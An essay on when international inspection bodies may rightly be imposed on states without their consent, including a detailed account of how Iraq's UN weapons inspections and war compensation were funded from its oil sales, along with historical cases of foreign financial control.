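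A Kaldor-Hicks improvement also raises a moral problem, because it leaves someone worse off and the total gain does not help the loser without compensation. Someone must also estimate the gains and losses. The river example assumes that both states know the damage and agree on its size, but governments rarely agree about the size of a danger that has not yet done any harm.

Guzman's proposal is much milder than his title suggests. He wants international organisations to issue more recommendations and codes of conduct without every member's approval, and he wants states to take them more seriously. He rejects unlimited delegation of power and thinks the state should remain the key political unit. His argument shows that requiring consent has drawbacks, but justifying armed backing for factory inspectors would take much more.

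### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane want a standard that people with different ideas of justice can share. If everyone supported only fully just institutions, no institution would get enough support to work, and progress towards justice needs working institutions. But if being useful were enough to make an institution legitimate, some institutions that nobody should support would qualify.

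They argue that state consent is not sufficient for legitimacy, because many governments systematically violate their citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and not necessary, because requiring every state's agreement would amount to a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". To the objection that consent protects weak states, they reply that weak states form the majority in multilateral institutions and have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those institutions than within them. That reply suits the UN General Assembly better than the Security Council, where five states hold vetoes. Since the Council is the organ that can impose inspectors, the objection still applies to imposed inspections.

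The consent of democracies counts for more. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, though a few may stay out. They suggest that states might have to reaffirm the founding treaty at intervals. This consent is not enough by itself. A weak democracy can hardly refuse to join a body like the WTO when staying out would be ruinous. Voters also have little control over international officials, who are separated from them by a long chain of delegation, and democratic governments answer to their own citizens, even when foreigners bear the consequences. A world democracy might fix this last problem, but Buchanan and Keohane see no prospect of one.

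An institution must also meet three substantive criteria. Minimal moral acceptability means that it does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would not be too burdensome. Institutional integrity means that it does not glaringly and repeatedly depart from its own procedures and goals.

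Their main example of failed integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under supervision to buy food and other civilian goods. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and neither the Council's supervisors nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own rules on accountability. Favouritism also counts against integrity, as when the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

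Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the three criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them, but they set no fixed threshold. A body that lacks integrity may still be legitimate if it protects basic rights and the alternatives are worse. But useful work on trade would not excuse human-rights abuses.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the criteria, since its staff know far more than they do. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require the institution to give reliable and understandable information to those who hold it to account. It must also let others see enough to challenge the arrangement itself, including who supervises the institution and by what standards. If it persistently refuses, they argue, outsiders may reasonably assume the worst, as a buyer may when a used-car dealer will not let a mechanic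 look under the bonnet.

Accountability to the wrong people does not make an institution legitimate. The World Bank has long been closely accountable to its largest donors, but this has done little for the people its loans affect. An inspectorate that reports only to the governments that demanded it has the same defect, even if its reports are careful.

The standard needs two adjustments before it fits an imposed oversight body. Buchanan and Keohane wrote mainly about institutions that "generally do not wield coercive power" and whose design and major actions require the consent of states. Their list includes the Security Council, but an inspectorate backed by bombers is not a typical case. Philosophers usually demand more of a state, which can use force against people, than Buchanan and Keohane demand of the WTO, so their criteria are better read as a minimum. A coercive inspectorate should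 probably also have some of the safeguards that courts give a suspect, such as equal treatment and a chance to contest findings before someone impartial.

Inspectors need some secrecy. Surprise inspections fail if the list of sites is published in advance, and a detailed report on a weapons laboratory may teach others how to build one. Buchanan and Keohane argue for a strong presumption of transparency that good reasons can override. For inspectors, that could mean keeping sites secret until they are inspected and weapon designs secret permanently, while publishing the rules for choosing sites, the number of searches and the findings.

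### Three kinds of state

A state that starts an aggressive war has the weakest grounds for objecting to oversight imposed without its consent. Sovereign equality protected Kuwait as much as Iraq, which invaded it, and a government that relies on others to respect its borders cannot treat that duty as optional for itself. Most lawyers consider the ban on aggressive war one of the few rules that bind every state, whether or not it agrees. Even a democracy's objection would carry little weight. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution created to restrain unjust wars does not lose legitimacy when a democracy waging one opposes it.

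The disagreement is over how far the authority reaches and how long it lasts. If legitimacy rests on consent, aggression suspends part of a state's sovereignty, so outsiders may do what is needed to repair the damage and prevent another attack. That would justify destroying Iraq's long-range missiles but not redesigning its school system. If legitimacy rests on total welfare, there is no such limit, since outsiders could always find something else in the country to improve. The outsiders' claim to authority also weakens over time, because the rulers who launched the war die or lose power and the restrictions then fall on people who had no part in it.

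In 1991, Foreign Minister Hussein complained that nobody was disarming Israel. That did not entitle Iraq to keep its weapons, just as a burglar cannot demand release because another burglar went free. But the complaint does bear on the Council's integrity, because if the Council disarms only states without powerful allies, others have reason to doubt that it is applying a principle.

A much harder case is a state that endangers others without breaking any rule it has accepted. Guzman's upriver polluter is in this position, because international law generally permits whatever it does not forbid. On a strict consent view, the downriver neighbour may bargain, shame and threaten to withhold aid, but it may not order the polluter to stop. That view is hard to defend, since the people downriver never agreed to the pollution. If consent matters because people should control their own lives, their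 consent matters too. Kumm accordingly limits the consent requirement where a state's choices raise questions of justice for people outside it.

The first accident at a dangerous pathogen laboratory or a frontier AI project might be too large for anyone to negotiate about afterwards. The evidence of danger is also likely to be worse. Anyone can measure poison in a river, but experts may disagree wildly about a technology that has harmed nobody yet. The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 were confident of a danger that turned out not to exist. Sponsors who want to impose oversight should therefore show their evidence to governments that do not share their interests. They should also publish a rule, give the state time to comply, and accept the same rule for their own facilities, because refusing inspection of their own laboratories would weaken their claim that laboratories of that kind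 are the problem.

Oversight of a state that has broken no rule should meet the same conditions as quarantine. A health authority may confine someone with a dangerous infection who has done nothing wrong, but it needs good evidence and has to let the person go once the danger has passed. Because the confinement is not a punishment, it should be no harsher than the danger requires.

Switzerland did not join the UN until 2002, and its absence did little harm and did not make the UN illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane mention this to show that an institution does not need every democracy's consent. But an institution can be legitimate for its members, and deserve non-interference from everyone else, without having any authority over outsiders, so the example does not show that the UN could rightly have governed Switzerland before it joined. Imposing inspectors on a state that merely declines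 to join would override its citizens' choice for little benefit.

Evidence of dangerous work would justify inspecting a state without its consent, but refusal to join is poor evidence of such work. The United States, for example, stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because it disliked the terms. Sponsors will reasonably answer that nobody can know a state is harmless without inspecting it, and they may also fear that firms will move forbidden work to countries that stay outside. Until there is better evidence, members can monitor those countries from outside and withhold sensitive goods. Even market exclusion needs some justification when staying out would ruin a small state. Withholding the technology that the regime controls is much easier to defend than withholding medicine.

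### Whether the overseen state should pay

Guzman's argument does not determine who should pay. If inspecting the upriver factories costs $10 million a year, the two states together are $50 million better off instead of $60 million, whichever of them pays the inspectors. Efficiency can justify the inspections, but a sponsor who wants to charge the overseen state needs a further argument.

Charging a state can also harm its people in a way that inspecting it does not. A levy on a poor country's exports may take money that would have bought food, and subsistence is one of the rights that Buchanan and Keohane say must not be traded for ordinary benefits. A body could therefore have legitimate authority to inspect but not to collect revenue.

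Liability for wrongdoing is the most familiar ground for charging a state without its consent. A state that destroys its neighbour's property owes compensation, and it seems fair that it should also pay for checks that its own conduct made necessary. Somebody impartial has to establish the wrong, and the charge has to match the loss or cost that the wrong caused. But states pay with their people's money, and Iraqis had not chosen Saddam Hussein and could not remove him. The usual reply is that the people of Kuwait had even less to do with the invasion, and that if Iraq did not pay, innocent people elsewhere would. That is a good reason to make Iraq pay something, but it does not justify collecting so much that Iraqis go hungry.

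Under the polluter-pays principle, which governments endorsed in the Rio Declaration of 1992, whoever causes pollution should in principle bear its cost. The principle applies even to a state that has broken no rule. Under a pure consent system, by contrast, the victim downriver may have to pay the polluter to stop. The principle supports a narrower charge than liability does, covering the cost of controlling the risk but no penalty. It also has to apply to everyone who creates the risk. If five states run dangerous laboratories and only one has to pay for inspections, that state is being charged because it lacks allies.

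The opposite tradition comes from the American colonists who objected in the 1760s to taxes imposed by a parliament in which they had no members. UN members pay assessed contributions too, but they vote on the scale and the budget in the General Assembly. A state forced to pay from its revenue may have no say over how much outsiders take or what they spend it on. Inspectors also have less reason to economise, or to finish, when somebody else covers their costs. An aggressor can hardly expect a veto over the budget of the body that disarms it, but it can reasonably expect to see the accounts, to challenge an item before an independent auditor, and to know the most it will have to pay.

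None of this supports charging a state that has merely declined to join. Sponsors might say that such a state benefits from safety that others pay for. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this kind of argument in 1974. He imagined neighbours who set up a public-address system and take turns entertaining the street, and argued that someone who has enjoyed listening does not, for that reason, owe a day of work when their turn comes. Many philosophers disagree when the good is vital, as defence is, but even they usually want the beneficiary to have some say in the scheme, and a non-party has none.

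### A checklist for a proposed body

Some of the questions below matter more than others. Persistent violation of basic rights should normally be enough to reject a proposal. Most other weaknesses count against a body but are not decisive, and sponsors can often fix them before it starts work.

1. What has the state done? If it has only declined to join, sponsors may keep their own technology from it, but they have no case for entering its territory or taking its money.
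2. Has anyone outside the sponsors' alliance examined the evidence of danger? Secret intelligence that only the sponsors have seen is a weak basis for coercion.
3. Would the sponsors accept the same rule at home? An exemption needs a reason other than the power to refuse.
4. Do rights-respecting democracies beyond the sponsoring group support the body, and will they get regular chances to withdraw that support?
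5. Could the inspections, the sanctions behind them or the charges cost people their food, their liberty or their physical safety? Count the effects on the population separately from those on its rulers.
6. Would something less intrusive, such as export controls or monitoring from outside, bring most of the benefit?
7. If the state would gain by cheating, what will change that? A body that cannot enforce its orders may impose the costs of coercion without providing the safety that was supposed to justify them.
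8. What will outsiders be able to read? At a minimum, they should have the rules for choosing sites, the accounts, and findings with dangerous technical details removed.
9. Can the overseen state contest a finding before someone whom the sponsors do not control?
10. If the state is to pay, is it paying for a wrong or for a risk? For a wrong, look for an impartial ruling and proof of the loss. For a risk, check that others who create it pay too. Either way, there should be a ceiling, and the population's basic needs should come first.
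11. What would the state have to do for the oversight to end, and who decides whether it has done so? If no conduct on its part could bring the oversight to an end, it has little reason to cooperate.

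## Charging the overseen state: the case of Iraq

After the Gulf War, the Security Council held Iraq liable for two sets of costs. In Resolution 687, it reaffirmed that Iraq was liable under international law for direct loss, environmental damage and injury resulting from the invasion of Kuwait. A court might have ordered much the same compensation. In Resolution 699, the Council made Iraq liable for the full cost of its disarmament. No general rule of international law obliges a state to pay the people who inspect it, so this debt existed only because the Council had imposed it. The Council meant to collect both debts from Iraq's oil exports, which had earned nearly all of the country's foreign currency until the embargo of August 1990 stopped them.

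In August 1991 the Council capped compensation payments at 30% of Iraq's oil exports, having asked the Secretary-General to propose a maximum that took into account the needs of the Iraqi people, the country's capacity to pay and the state of its economy. Inspection costs had no such cap, so Iraq owed whatever the inspectors spent, and it had no say in their budget.

### A charge that depends on sales

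In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19* (May 1991), Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar described five ways to collect the compensation. Iraq could pay a percentage within 30 days of each export, or deposit lump sums in advance. The UN could take a share of the oil itself and sell it. The buyer could pay the compensation fund directly, or pay into an escrow account, and in both cases Iraq would get what was left. He warned that all five needed Iraq's cooperation.

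Some ways of charging an overseen state depend more on its cooperation than others. A government that collects its own oil money can default on what it owes. If buyers pay into an escrow account, the government never holds the money, so it can withhold payment only by refusing to sell oil.

In Resolutions 706 and 712, of August and September 1991, the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell up to $1.6 billion of oil over six months, with the proceeds going into a UN escrow account. The sanctions committee, on which every Council member sat, would approve each sale. Thirty percent of the money, or up to $480 million, would go to compensation. The rest would pay for the weapons inspections, the return of stolen Kuwaiti property, half the cost of marking the border with Kuwait, and food, medicine and other civilian goods for Iraqis.

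Iraq refused. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), Iraqi and UN officials held several rounds of talks in 1992 and another in July 1993. The Iraqis wanted a second export route besides the pipeline through Turkey, and money for spare parts and oil production. They objected to UN staff distributing goods in the Kurdish north and to UN inspectors in the offices of the state oil company. The two sides had a draft agreement in July 1993, but the Iraqi delegation suddenly went home.

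### Paying inspectors without oil

UNSCOM, the main inspectorate, could not wait for Iraq to change its mind. The UN Security Council had provided for such a funding gap in Resolution 699, which encouraged members to give as much help as they could, in cash and in kind. At first, members gave only about $2 million in cash.

In October 1992, the Council turned to money that Iraq could not withhold. Resolution 778 required governments holding the proceeds of Iraqi oil sales, frozen since the start of the embargo, to transfer some or all of them to a UN escrow account. This reversed an earlier position, since Pérez de Cuéllar had concluded in 1991 that the Council did not intend to use frozen assets. The Council also urged governments to contribute their own money. The vote was 14 to none, with China abstaining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003).

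The transfers were formally loans, which the UN had to repay with interest once Iraq was selling oil again, so Iraq would still pay the bill eventually. At the end of 2002 the UN still owed $262 million in principal and $150 million in interest, according to the accounts in the United Nations' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2006), and it repaid the last of the money in June 2003.

The United Nations' *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993) lists all the cash that UNSCOM had received since April 1991.

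| Source | $ million |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, through the escrow account | 30.0 |
| Other money from the escrow account | 3.0 |
| Loans from Japan and the United States | 4.5 |
| Gifts from the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Kingdom | 4.9 |
| Iraq | 0 |
| Total | 42.4 |

The frozen assets seem to have contributed little to the inspections in this period, because Saudi Arabia had provided most of the escrow money. Without that one payment, UNSCOM would have had about $12 million for more than two years of work.

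By the end of May 1993, UNSCOM had spent $39.8 million. It had also just taken on the largest expense in its history, a $24.6 million contract with Russia's atomic energy ministry to remove used reactor fuel from Iraq. The contract had to be paid first from any new income, and UNSCOM expected to be $35 million short by the end of the year. The UN's military observers on the Iraq-Kuwait border didn't face this shortfall, because member states owed assessed contributions for them. The UN General Assembly's *Financing of the United Nations Iraq-Kuwait Observation Mission* (1991) divided a six-month bill of $33.6 million among member states.

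UNSCOM could operate largely because governments lent it people and equipment. About two-thirds of its 140 staff in June 1993 were on loan, and other countries supplied its helicopters and transport planes. A United Nations history of the commission puts its cash costs at $25–30 million a year and values the help in kind at about twice that, which makes the full cost roughly $75–90 million a year. Most governments that answered UNSCOM's enquiry said their help was a gift, though Germany wanted $10 million back for air support. Even after oil money arrived, Iraq probably paid only about a third of the "full costs" for which the Council had made it liable.

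Those who did want repayment could wait a long time. At the end of 2004 the accounts still showed a debt to Germany of $579,268 for helicopter flights. According to the United Nations auditors, the debt had been outstanding since 1992 because officials could not agree on whether the rules for spending Iraq's oil money allowed the payment.

### A billion dollars through the escrow account

In April 1995 the Council tried again. It unanimously adopted Resolution 986, which allowed Iraq to sell $1 billion of oil every 90 days through a southern port as well as the Turkish pipeline. Iraq rejected this offer too, but negotiated in early 1996 and signed an agreement in May. Exports under what became known as the Oil-for-Food Programme began in December 1996.

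Iraq's state oil company chose each buyer and signed the contract. Oil experts appointed by the UN reviewed the price, and the buyer paid into an escrow account at the New York branch of the French bank BNP. The UN then divided the money by fixed percentages. Iraq also chose most suppliers of civilian goods, and the bank paid them after UN agents confirmed that the goods had arrived. The government could not legally hold the money, but it used its power to choose buyers and suppliers to collect illegal surcharges and kickbacks.

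The auditors' report gives the exact percentages. The table shows what they meant for every $1 billion of oil.

| Use | From December 1996 | From December 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian goods, central and southern Iraq | $530.34 million | $590.34 million |
| Civilian goods, Kurdish north | $130 million | $130 million |
| Compensation | $300 million | $250 million |
| UN administration of the programme | $22.15 million | $22.15 million |
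| Weapons inspection | $7.51 million | $7.51 million |
| Repayment of loans under Resolution 778 | $10 million | Taken from the first line |

The repayments were limited to $10 million every 90 days, which was 1% of the sales the Council first allowed. The Council suspended the repayments in December 1999, and from June 2000 that 1% went to civilian goods. In December 2000, Resolution 1330 cut compensation from 30% to 25%, gave the difference to civilian goods in the centre and south, and resumed the repayments at their old limit. Sales were larger by then, so the repayments took only about $4 million of each $1 billion. Civilian goods received about $716 million of each $1 billion, up from $660 million.

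Most accounts, including the Independent Inquiry Committee's chart of the programme, give the inspection share as 0.8%, which is rounded from 0.751%. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil between 1996 and 2003, so the inspectors' share comes to about $482 million at 0.751% and about $514 million at 0.8%. The $31 million difference would have covered UNSCOM's cash costs for a year.

Inspection was a small item. The UN's administration of the programme took almost three times as much, and compensation took 40 times as much until it was reduced in 2000.

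### The price of a boycott

An oversight body funded by a share of a state's exports depends on that state's willingness to export. Under the 1996 shares, 0.751% of Iraq's oil revenue went to inspectors and 66.034% bought civilian goods. If Iraq had stopped selling oil, it would have lost about $88 of civilian goods for every dollar it denied the inspectors. A government that only wanted to cut off the inspectors' funding would therefore have been unlikely to stop exporting.

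This calculation is right only if the government values a dollar of civilian goods at a dollar. A dictatorship may value it at only a fraction of that, *a*. The government may also expect holding out to bring other gains, such as an earlier end to the embargo. If those gains are worth *V*, the government will sell only when *asR* is greater than *V*.

The inspectors' share, t, does not appear in this condition, so cutting it from 0.75% to 0.5% would hardly make a boycott less likely (unless the government's main aim was to hurt the inspectors, in which case t would affect V). The inspectors' income depends on a bargain over matters that have little to do with them.

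The years from 1991 to 1996 fit this account fairly well. The boycott cut the inspectors' oil income to zero, but Iraq had other reasons for it. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, Iraqi leaders feared that an oil-for-food arrangement would delay the end of the embargo. None of the objections the Committee lists from the 1993 talks concerned the inspectors' share. When those talks broke off, Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, was in Baghdad, and his visit had given the leadership the impression that the embargo might soon end anyway. The foreign minister later said that Iraq would "wait and suffer" until it did. The value of *a* was low because the people who would bear most of the suffering had no part in the decision.

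The events of 1995 are a better test, because the offer changed first and Iraq's prospects changed later. Resolution 986 improved on the 1991 terms, with larger sales, a second export route and more Iraqi control over distribution. Iraq still refused, while UNSCOM was reporting good progress and some Council members wanted to ease the embargo. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a mass of documents on weapons work it had concealed, and its hopes of early relief collapsed, which lowered V. Within months it was negotiating over the resolution it had rejected, with the 30% deduction still in place.

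One case cannot prove this. Iraq's economy was much worse by 1996, which would have raised the value of any imports, and UN negotiators had more room to settle details than in 1992. But the record contains no evidence that a smaller inspection share would have led Iraq to agree sooner.

Iraq's refusal to sell oil did not stop the inspections, because other governments wanted them enough to pay for them. But it did delay Iraq's compensation payments. In January 1992, Iraq asked for five years' grace before its first contribution to the compensation fund (United Nations, 1992). By refusing to sell oil, it was able to postpone those contributions for almost exactly five years without permission.

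Iraq later used the same tactic, stopping oil exports for about a month in June 2001 to protest British and American plans to redesign the sanctions, and again in April 2002 to protest Israeli operations in the West Bank. By then the stoppages would not have affected the inspectors' work, because they had far more money than they could spend.

### Too much money

Iraq sold $4.3 billion of oil in the programme's first two half-year periods. The inspection share of 0.751% came to $32 million, slightly more than UNSCOM's cash costs. The inspectors' income then grew with oil sales, even though their workload did not increase.

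In February 1998 the Council more than doubled the limit on Iraq's oil sales, and in December 1999 it removed the limit in Resolution 1284, which also made Iraq liable for the full costs of UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. Oil prices were also rising. In the year to December 2000, Iraq sold $17.9 billion of oil, and the inspection share came to $134 million. A share of 0.17% would have raised $30 million. The Council cut the compensation share that December but left the inspection share unchanged.

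UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and UNMOVIC's did not arrive until November 2002. While they were absent, from May 1999 to May 2002, sales under the programme came to $40.8 billion, and the inspectors' share was about $307 million.

UNMOVIC kept operating after the invasion ended its income from Iraqi oil. The last oil shipment under the Oil-for-Food Programme left on 20 March 2003. In Resolution 1483, of 22 May, the Council lifted the civilian sanctions and gave the UN six months to close the programme, but said only that it intended to revisit UNMOVIC's mandate. UNMOVIC went on training experts, studying satellite images and compiling a history of Iraq's weapons programmes. It spent $16.7 million in 2004, a third of which was covered by interest, and had $345.9 million at the end of the year. At that rate, it could have continued for another 20 years. The United Nations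 auditors expressed concern that events might have made some of its goals obsolete.

By June 2005 the balance had fallen to about $121.1 million (Annan, 2005, *Letter dated 2 November 2005 from the Secretary-General*). That month the Council approved the use of $20.3 million to settle Iraq's unpaid UN membership dues and other assessments. The letter does not explain the rest of the fall. In November, at Iraq's request, Annan proposed using another $2.2 million and €226,000 to pay Iraq's arrears to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The money had been taken from Iraq to pay for inspections, and the agency was one of the organisations that had inspected it. The Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007 and ordered the return of the unspent money to Iraq.

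For four years the Council's members could not agree on how to end UNMOVIC's mandate, and its full account made it easy to put off the decision. If member states had had to provide the $17 million a year for UNMOVIC to monitor Iraq while large numbers of American troops were there, somebody would probably have questioned the spending sooner.

The shortage of 1993 and the surplus of 2004 both arose because the inspectors' costs depended on how much work they had to do, while their intended income depended on how much oil Iraq sold. A percentage of oil sales can match those costs only by chance, as it did in 1997.

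### Compensation after Saddam Hussein

The UN Compensation Commission collected far more money than the inspectors did, and for much longer. It paid the full $52.4 billion it awarded. The fund that paid these awards also covered the Commission's own expenses, so Iraq paid for the officials who assessed the claims against it.

Applying the fixed shares to the programme's oil sales gives about $18 billion for the compensation fund between 1996 and 2003. The other $34 billion or so, nearly two-thirds of the total, therefore came from Iraq after Saddam Hussein fell. The Council lowered the rate to 5% of oil sales in Resolution 1483 but did not cancel the debt. The lower rate eventually raised more money because exports grew a great deal.

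The Commission suspended collection in October 2014, when Iraq was fighting the Islamic State group and oil prices were falling. It resumed in 2018 at a lower rate. The largest award, $14.7 billion, was for damage to Kuwait's oil fields and the resulting loss of production and sales. The Commission made its final payment, on this award, in January 2022 and closed at the end of that year.

The timing of the payments was defensible in one respect, because the Commission dealt with small claims by individuals before those of companies and governments. Pérez de Cuéllar had seen merit in this order in 1991. Much of the early money went to migrant workers, many from poor countries, who had fled Kuwait and lost their jobs and savings.

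### Who bore the cost

When the Council debated Resolution 1284 in December 1999, France's representative said that the sanctions were striking at the people of Iraq. Kuwait's representative answered that Iraq's government alone was responsible for their suffering, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). Both were speaking about the sanctions as a whole, and it is easy to blame the charges on oil revenue for harm that the embargo did. (The scale of that harm is itself disputed. Later surveys contradicted the most widely quoted estimates of child deaths.)

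The inspection charge is unlikely to have done much damage. It came to $482 million over more than six years, or roughly $3 a year for each of Iraq's about 23 million people. Abolishing it would have added barely 1% to the money for civilian goods, though one can still object to the principle or to the lack of a ceiling.

Compensation was a much heavier burden, taking almost $1.3 billion in the programme's first year. Without it, the civilian budget would have been 45% larger. The Council had said in 1991 that the maximum rate must take account of the needs of the Iraqi people. It set that maximum at 30% before anyone knew how little oil Iraq would be selling, then applied the full rate to sales that it had limited and had justified as relief for civilians.

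The deduction probably mattered less later. At the end of 2002 the escrow accounts held $5.5 billion that the UN had not committed to any contract, so a lack of money was no longer the main thing keeping goods out of Iraq. If the deduction deprived people of food or medicine, it did so mostly in the first two or three years.

The reply that Iraq owed the money is strong. The invasion was unlawful, the losses were real, and many victims were poorer than the average Iraqi had been before the war. Iraq's government also did more than the levy to keep food out of the country. It waited 20 months after the Council adopted Resolution 986 to start selling oil. Sales in that time would have provided about $4.4 billion for civilians, while compensation took $2.8 billion in the programme's first two years.

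The Council could still have honored the debt by reserving a fixed sum for civilian needs and taking compensation only from what Iraq earned above it, instead of giving the fund 30% of oil revenue starting with the first barrel. Claimants would have waited longer. This would have been hard on the migrant workers, but other governments could have advanced the relatively small sums due to them, much as Saudi Arabia advanced money for the inspectors. Kuwait's oil company could afford to wait, and ended up waiting until 2022 anyway.

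The payments after 2003 are open to a different objection, because they came from governments that had replaced the one responsible. States normally keep their debts when their rulers change, and victims would have little protection if they did not. Creditors can choose to forgive debts, however, and in 2004 the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments, agreed to cancel 80% of what Iraq owed its members, on the grounds that the country could not recover under the old debts. But Kuwait and the other claimants received everything the Commission had awarded them. By the time of the last payment, most Iraqis had been born after the invasion.

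## Earlier and later cases of charging the overseen state

European creditors ran part of the Ottoman tax system from 1881, more than a century before the UN put Iraq's oil money into an escrow account. After the First World War, the Allies made Germany pay for the officers who disarmed it. Lebanon later owed almost half the budget of a court its parliament had never approved, and the European Union now lends to Ukraine against Russian reserves it has frozen but not taken.

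| Case | What outsiders took or claimed | Who collected it | What it paid for | How the state responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, from 1881 | Taxes on salt, tobacco, spirits, stamps, fish and silk | A bondholders' council with mostly Ottoman staff | Defaulted bonds | Cooperated and borrowed again |
| Greece, from 1898 | State monopolies, tobacco and stamp duties, Piraeus customs | A Greek company and Greek officials, under six foreign delegates | Old bonds and a war indemnity | Complied and borrowed again |
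| Germany, 1920–1927 | 28.8 million gold marks | The Allies, through the reparation accounts | Arms inspectors | Obstructed the inspectors |
| Lebanon, 2009–2023 | 49% of a court's budget | Nobody; the government had to send it | Judges, prosecutors and staff | Paid after political fights, then stopped |
| Russia, from 2024 | Profits on frozen reserves | The EU, from the company holding them | Aid and loans to Ukraine | Sued and threatened to retaliate |

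### Taxes in foreign hands

The Ottoman government stopped paying its foreign bondholders in full in 1875. By 1878 it had lost a war with Russia, and European governments were discussing an international commission to run its finances. Sultan Abdülhamid II avoided this by negotiating with the bondholders himself. His Decree of Muharrem, issued in December 1881, cut the debt by nearly half. In return, it assigned certain revenues to a new body, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, until the empire had repaid the rest. These revenues included the salt and tobacco monopolies, stamp duty, the tax on spirits, the fish tax around Istanbul and the silk tithe in several districts.

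A council of seven, most of them delegates of European bondholders, ran the Ottoman Public Debt Administration. At its peak it had about 9,000 employees, more than the Ottoman finance ministry. Europeans held many of the senior posts, but nearly all the staff who weighed salt or sold stamps were Ottoman subjects. From 1903 the government received three-quarters of whatever the assigned taxes raised above a fixed sum, so it gained when collections rose. The council had more trouble with tobacco, which it leased to a foreign-owned company whose armed guards fought smugglers for decades.

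Greece defaulted in 1893 and lost a war with the Ottoman Empire in 1897. It could not pay the war indemnity without a foreign loan, and the great powers made control of its revenues a condition of peace. The International Financial Commission, with one delegate from each of six powers, started work in 1898. The commission's revenues came from monopolies on salt, matches, paraffin, playing cards, cigarette paper and emery from Naxos, along with tobacco duty, stamp duty and the customs of Piraeus, the port of Athens. The delegates needed only a small office, because a Greek company collected most of the money and Greek officials kept running the customs house.

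*Sovereign Debt and International Financial Control* (Tunçer, 2015) compares these two cases with Egypt, which defaulted in 1876, and Serbia, which defaulted in 1895. International control of the debtor's finances followed in all four cases.

The Ottoman Empire and Greece had both consented on paper. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) describes the Ottoman decree as a domestic law that was in effect an agreement with foreign creditors. It also cites the legal scholar Edwin Borchard's view that the Greek law was a sovereign act in appearance only. The sultan had more room to bargain than Greece did, and he got a large debt reduction in return for signing. Neither government agreed freely in the sense used here, but each passed the law that its own officials then applied.

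### What financial control did for credit

The economists Mitchener and Weidenmier studied why governments repay foreigners who have little legal means of making them pay. They counted 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. In 12 of these, creditor governments used "supersanctions", their term for military pressure or foreign control of the debtor's finances. In six others, private creditors took assets such as railways or land.

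To estimate how investors judged the risk of another default, they used the prices at which governments sold new bonds. Suppose that a bond yields *R* percent a year, that British government bonds yield a safe *S* percent, and that a default would wipe out the whole principal. An investor who cares only about average returns finds the two equally attractive when the probability of default, *p*, satisfies

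*R*(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = *S*, which gives *p* = (*R* − *S*) / (*R* + 100).

With yields of 8% and 3%, for example, *p* is 5/108, or about 4.6%.

After foreign control began, this probability fell from 4.9% to 1.7% for the Ottoman Empire, from 3.1% to 1.1% for Greece and from 4.4% to 0.6% for Egypt. It also fell for Costa Rica but rose slightly for Nicaragua. Mitchener and Weidenmier report an average fall of 63%, although the figures they list for the five countries give a fall closer to 56%. For bonds already on the market, the gap between their yields and British yields narrowed by about 8 percentage points on average. To account for a possible general rise in demand for foreign bonds, the economists subtracted the same gap for Chile, which had repaid faithfully, and still found a significant fall.

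The countries were in default for nearly 47% of the period before the supersanctions and almost never afterwards. Mitchener and Weidenmier concede that they have no true counterfactual, since some of these governments might have reformed anyway, but they think this unlikely because most were serial defaulters. A harder problem is that creditor governments mostly intervened where they had strategic interests. In Egypt, for example, investors may have been responding to Britain's continued naval interest in the country as much as to any improvement in how it managed its finances.

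The type of control mattered. Only Egypt, Greece and the Ottoman Empire, which were under foreign financial control for 15 to 32 years, went on to borrow large sums in London. Sending gunboats got old debts paid but did little to attract new lenders. Private creditors who took railways or land did even worse, and three of the six countries involved defaulted again within a decade.

The contribution of local collectors is harder to judge because local people did most of the collecting in all three countries that borrowed heavily again. They cost less than Europeans, knew the taxpayers and probably attracted less hostility. Foreign bondholders had less control in Serbia than elsewhere, so it would be the best test of how little foreign involvement is enough, but it sold no new bonds in London from which to measure the effect.

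Lower interest rates are also a creditor's measure of success. Mitchener and Weidenmier estimate that under foreign control, trade fell by more than 40% in Egypt and by 15% to 20% in Greece. For the Ottoman Empire, one of their two estimates shows a fall of about a quarter and the other no significant change. They suggest that trade fell because rulers could no longer borrow to import luxuries and because merchants smuggled more once customs collection improved. Tunisia and Morocco lost much more, because international control of their customs houses ended in French protectorates. A government that received such an offer in 1900 therefore had good reason to wonder what would come next.

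These bodies charged states mainly for their debts, with the cost of the collectors added, and none existed to inspect anything. Venezuela came closer to paying for enforcement. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports in 1902 after it defaulted, and in 1904 arbitrators at The Hague gave the three countries priority over other creditors. Mitchener and Weidenmier explain that the three had paid for the force that benefited every creditor.

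### Germany pays for its inspectors

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles contains the clearest early example of a state paying for its own inspection. Article 207 required Germany to pay for the upkeep of the Inter-Allied Commissions of Control and all the costs of their work. The commissions, one each for the army, the navy and aviation, could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. Article 206 also required Germany to supply, at its own cost, the labour and materials for destroying its weapons.

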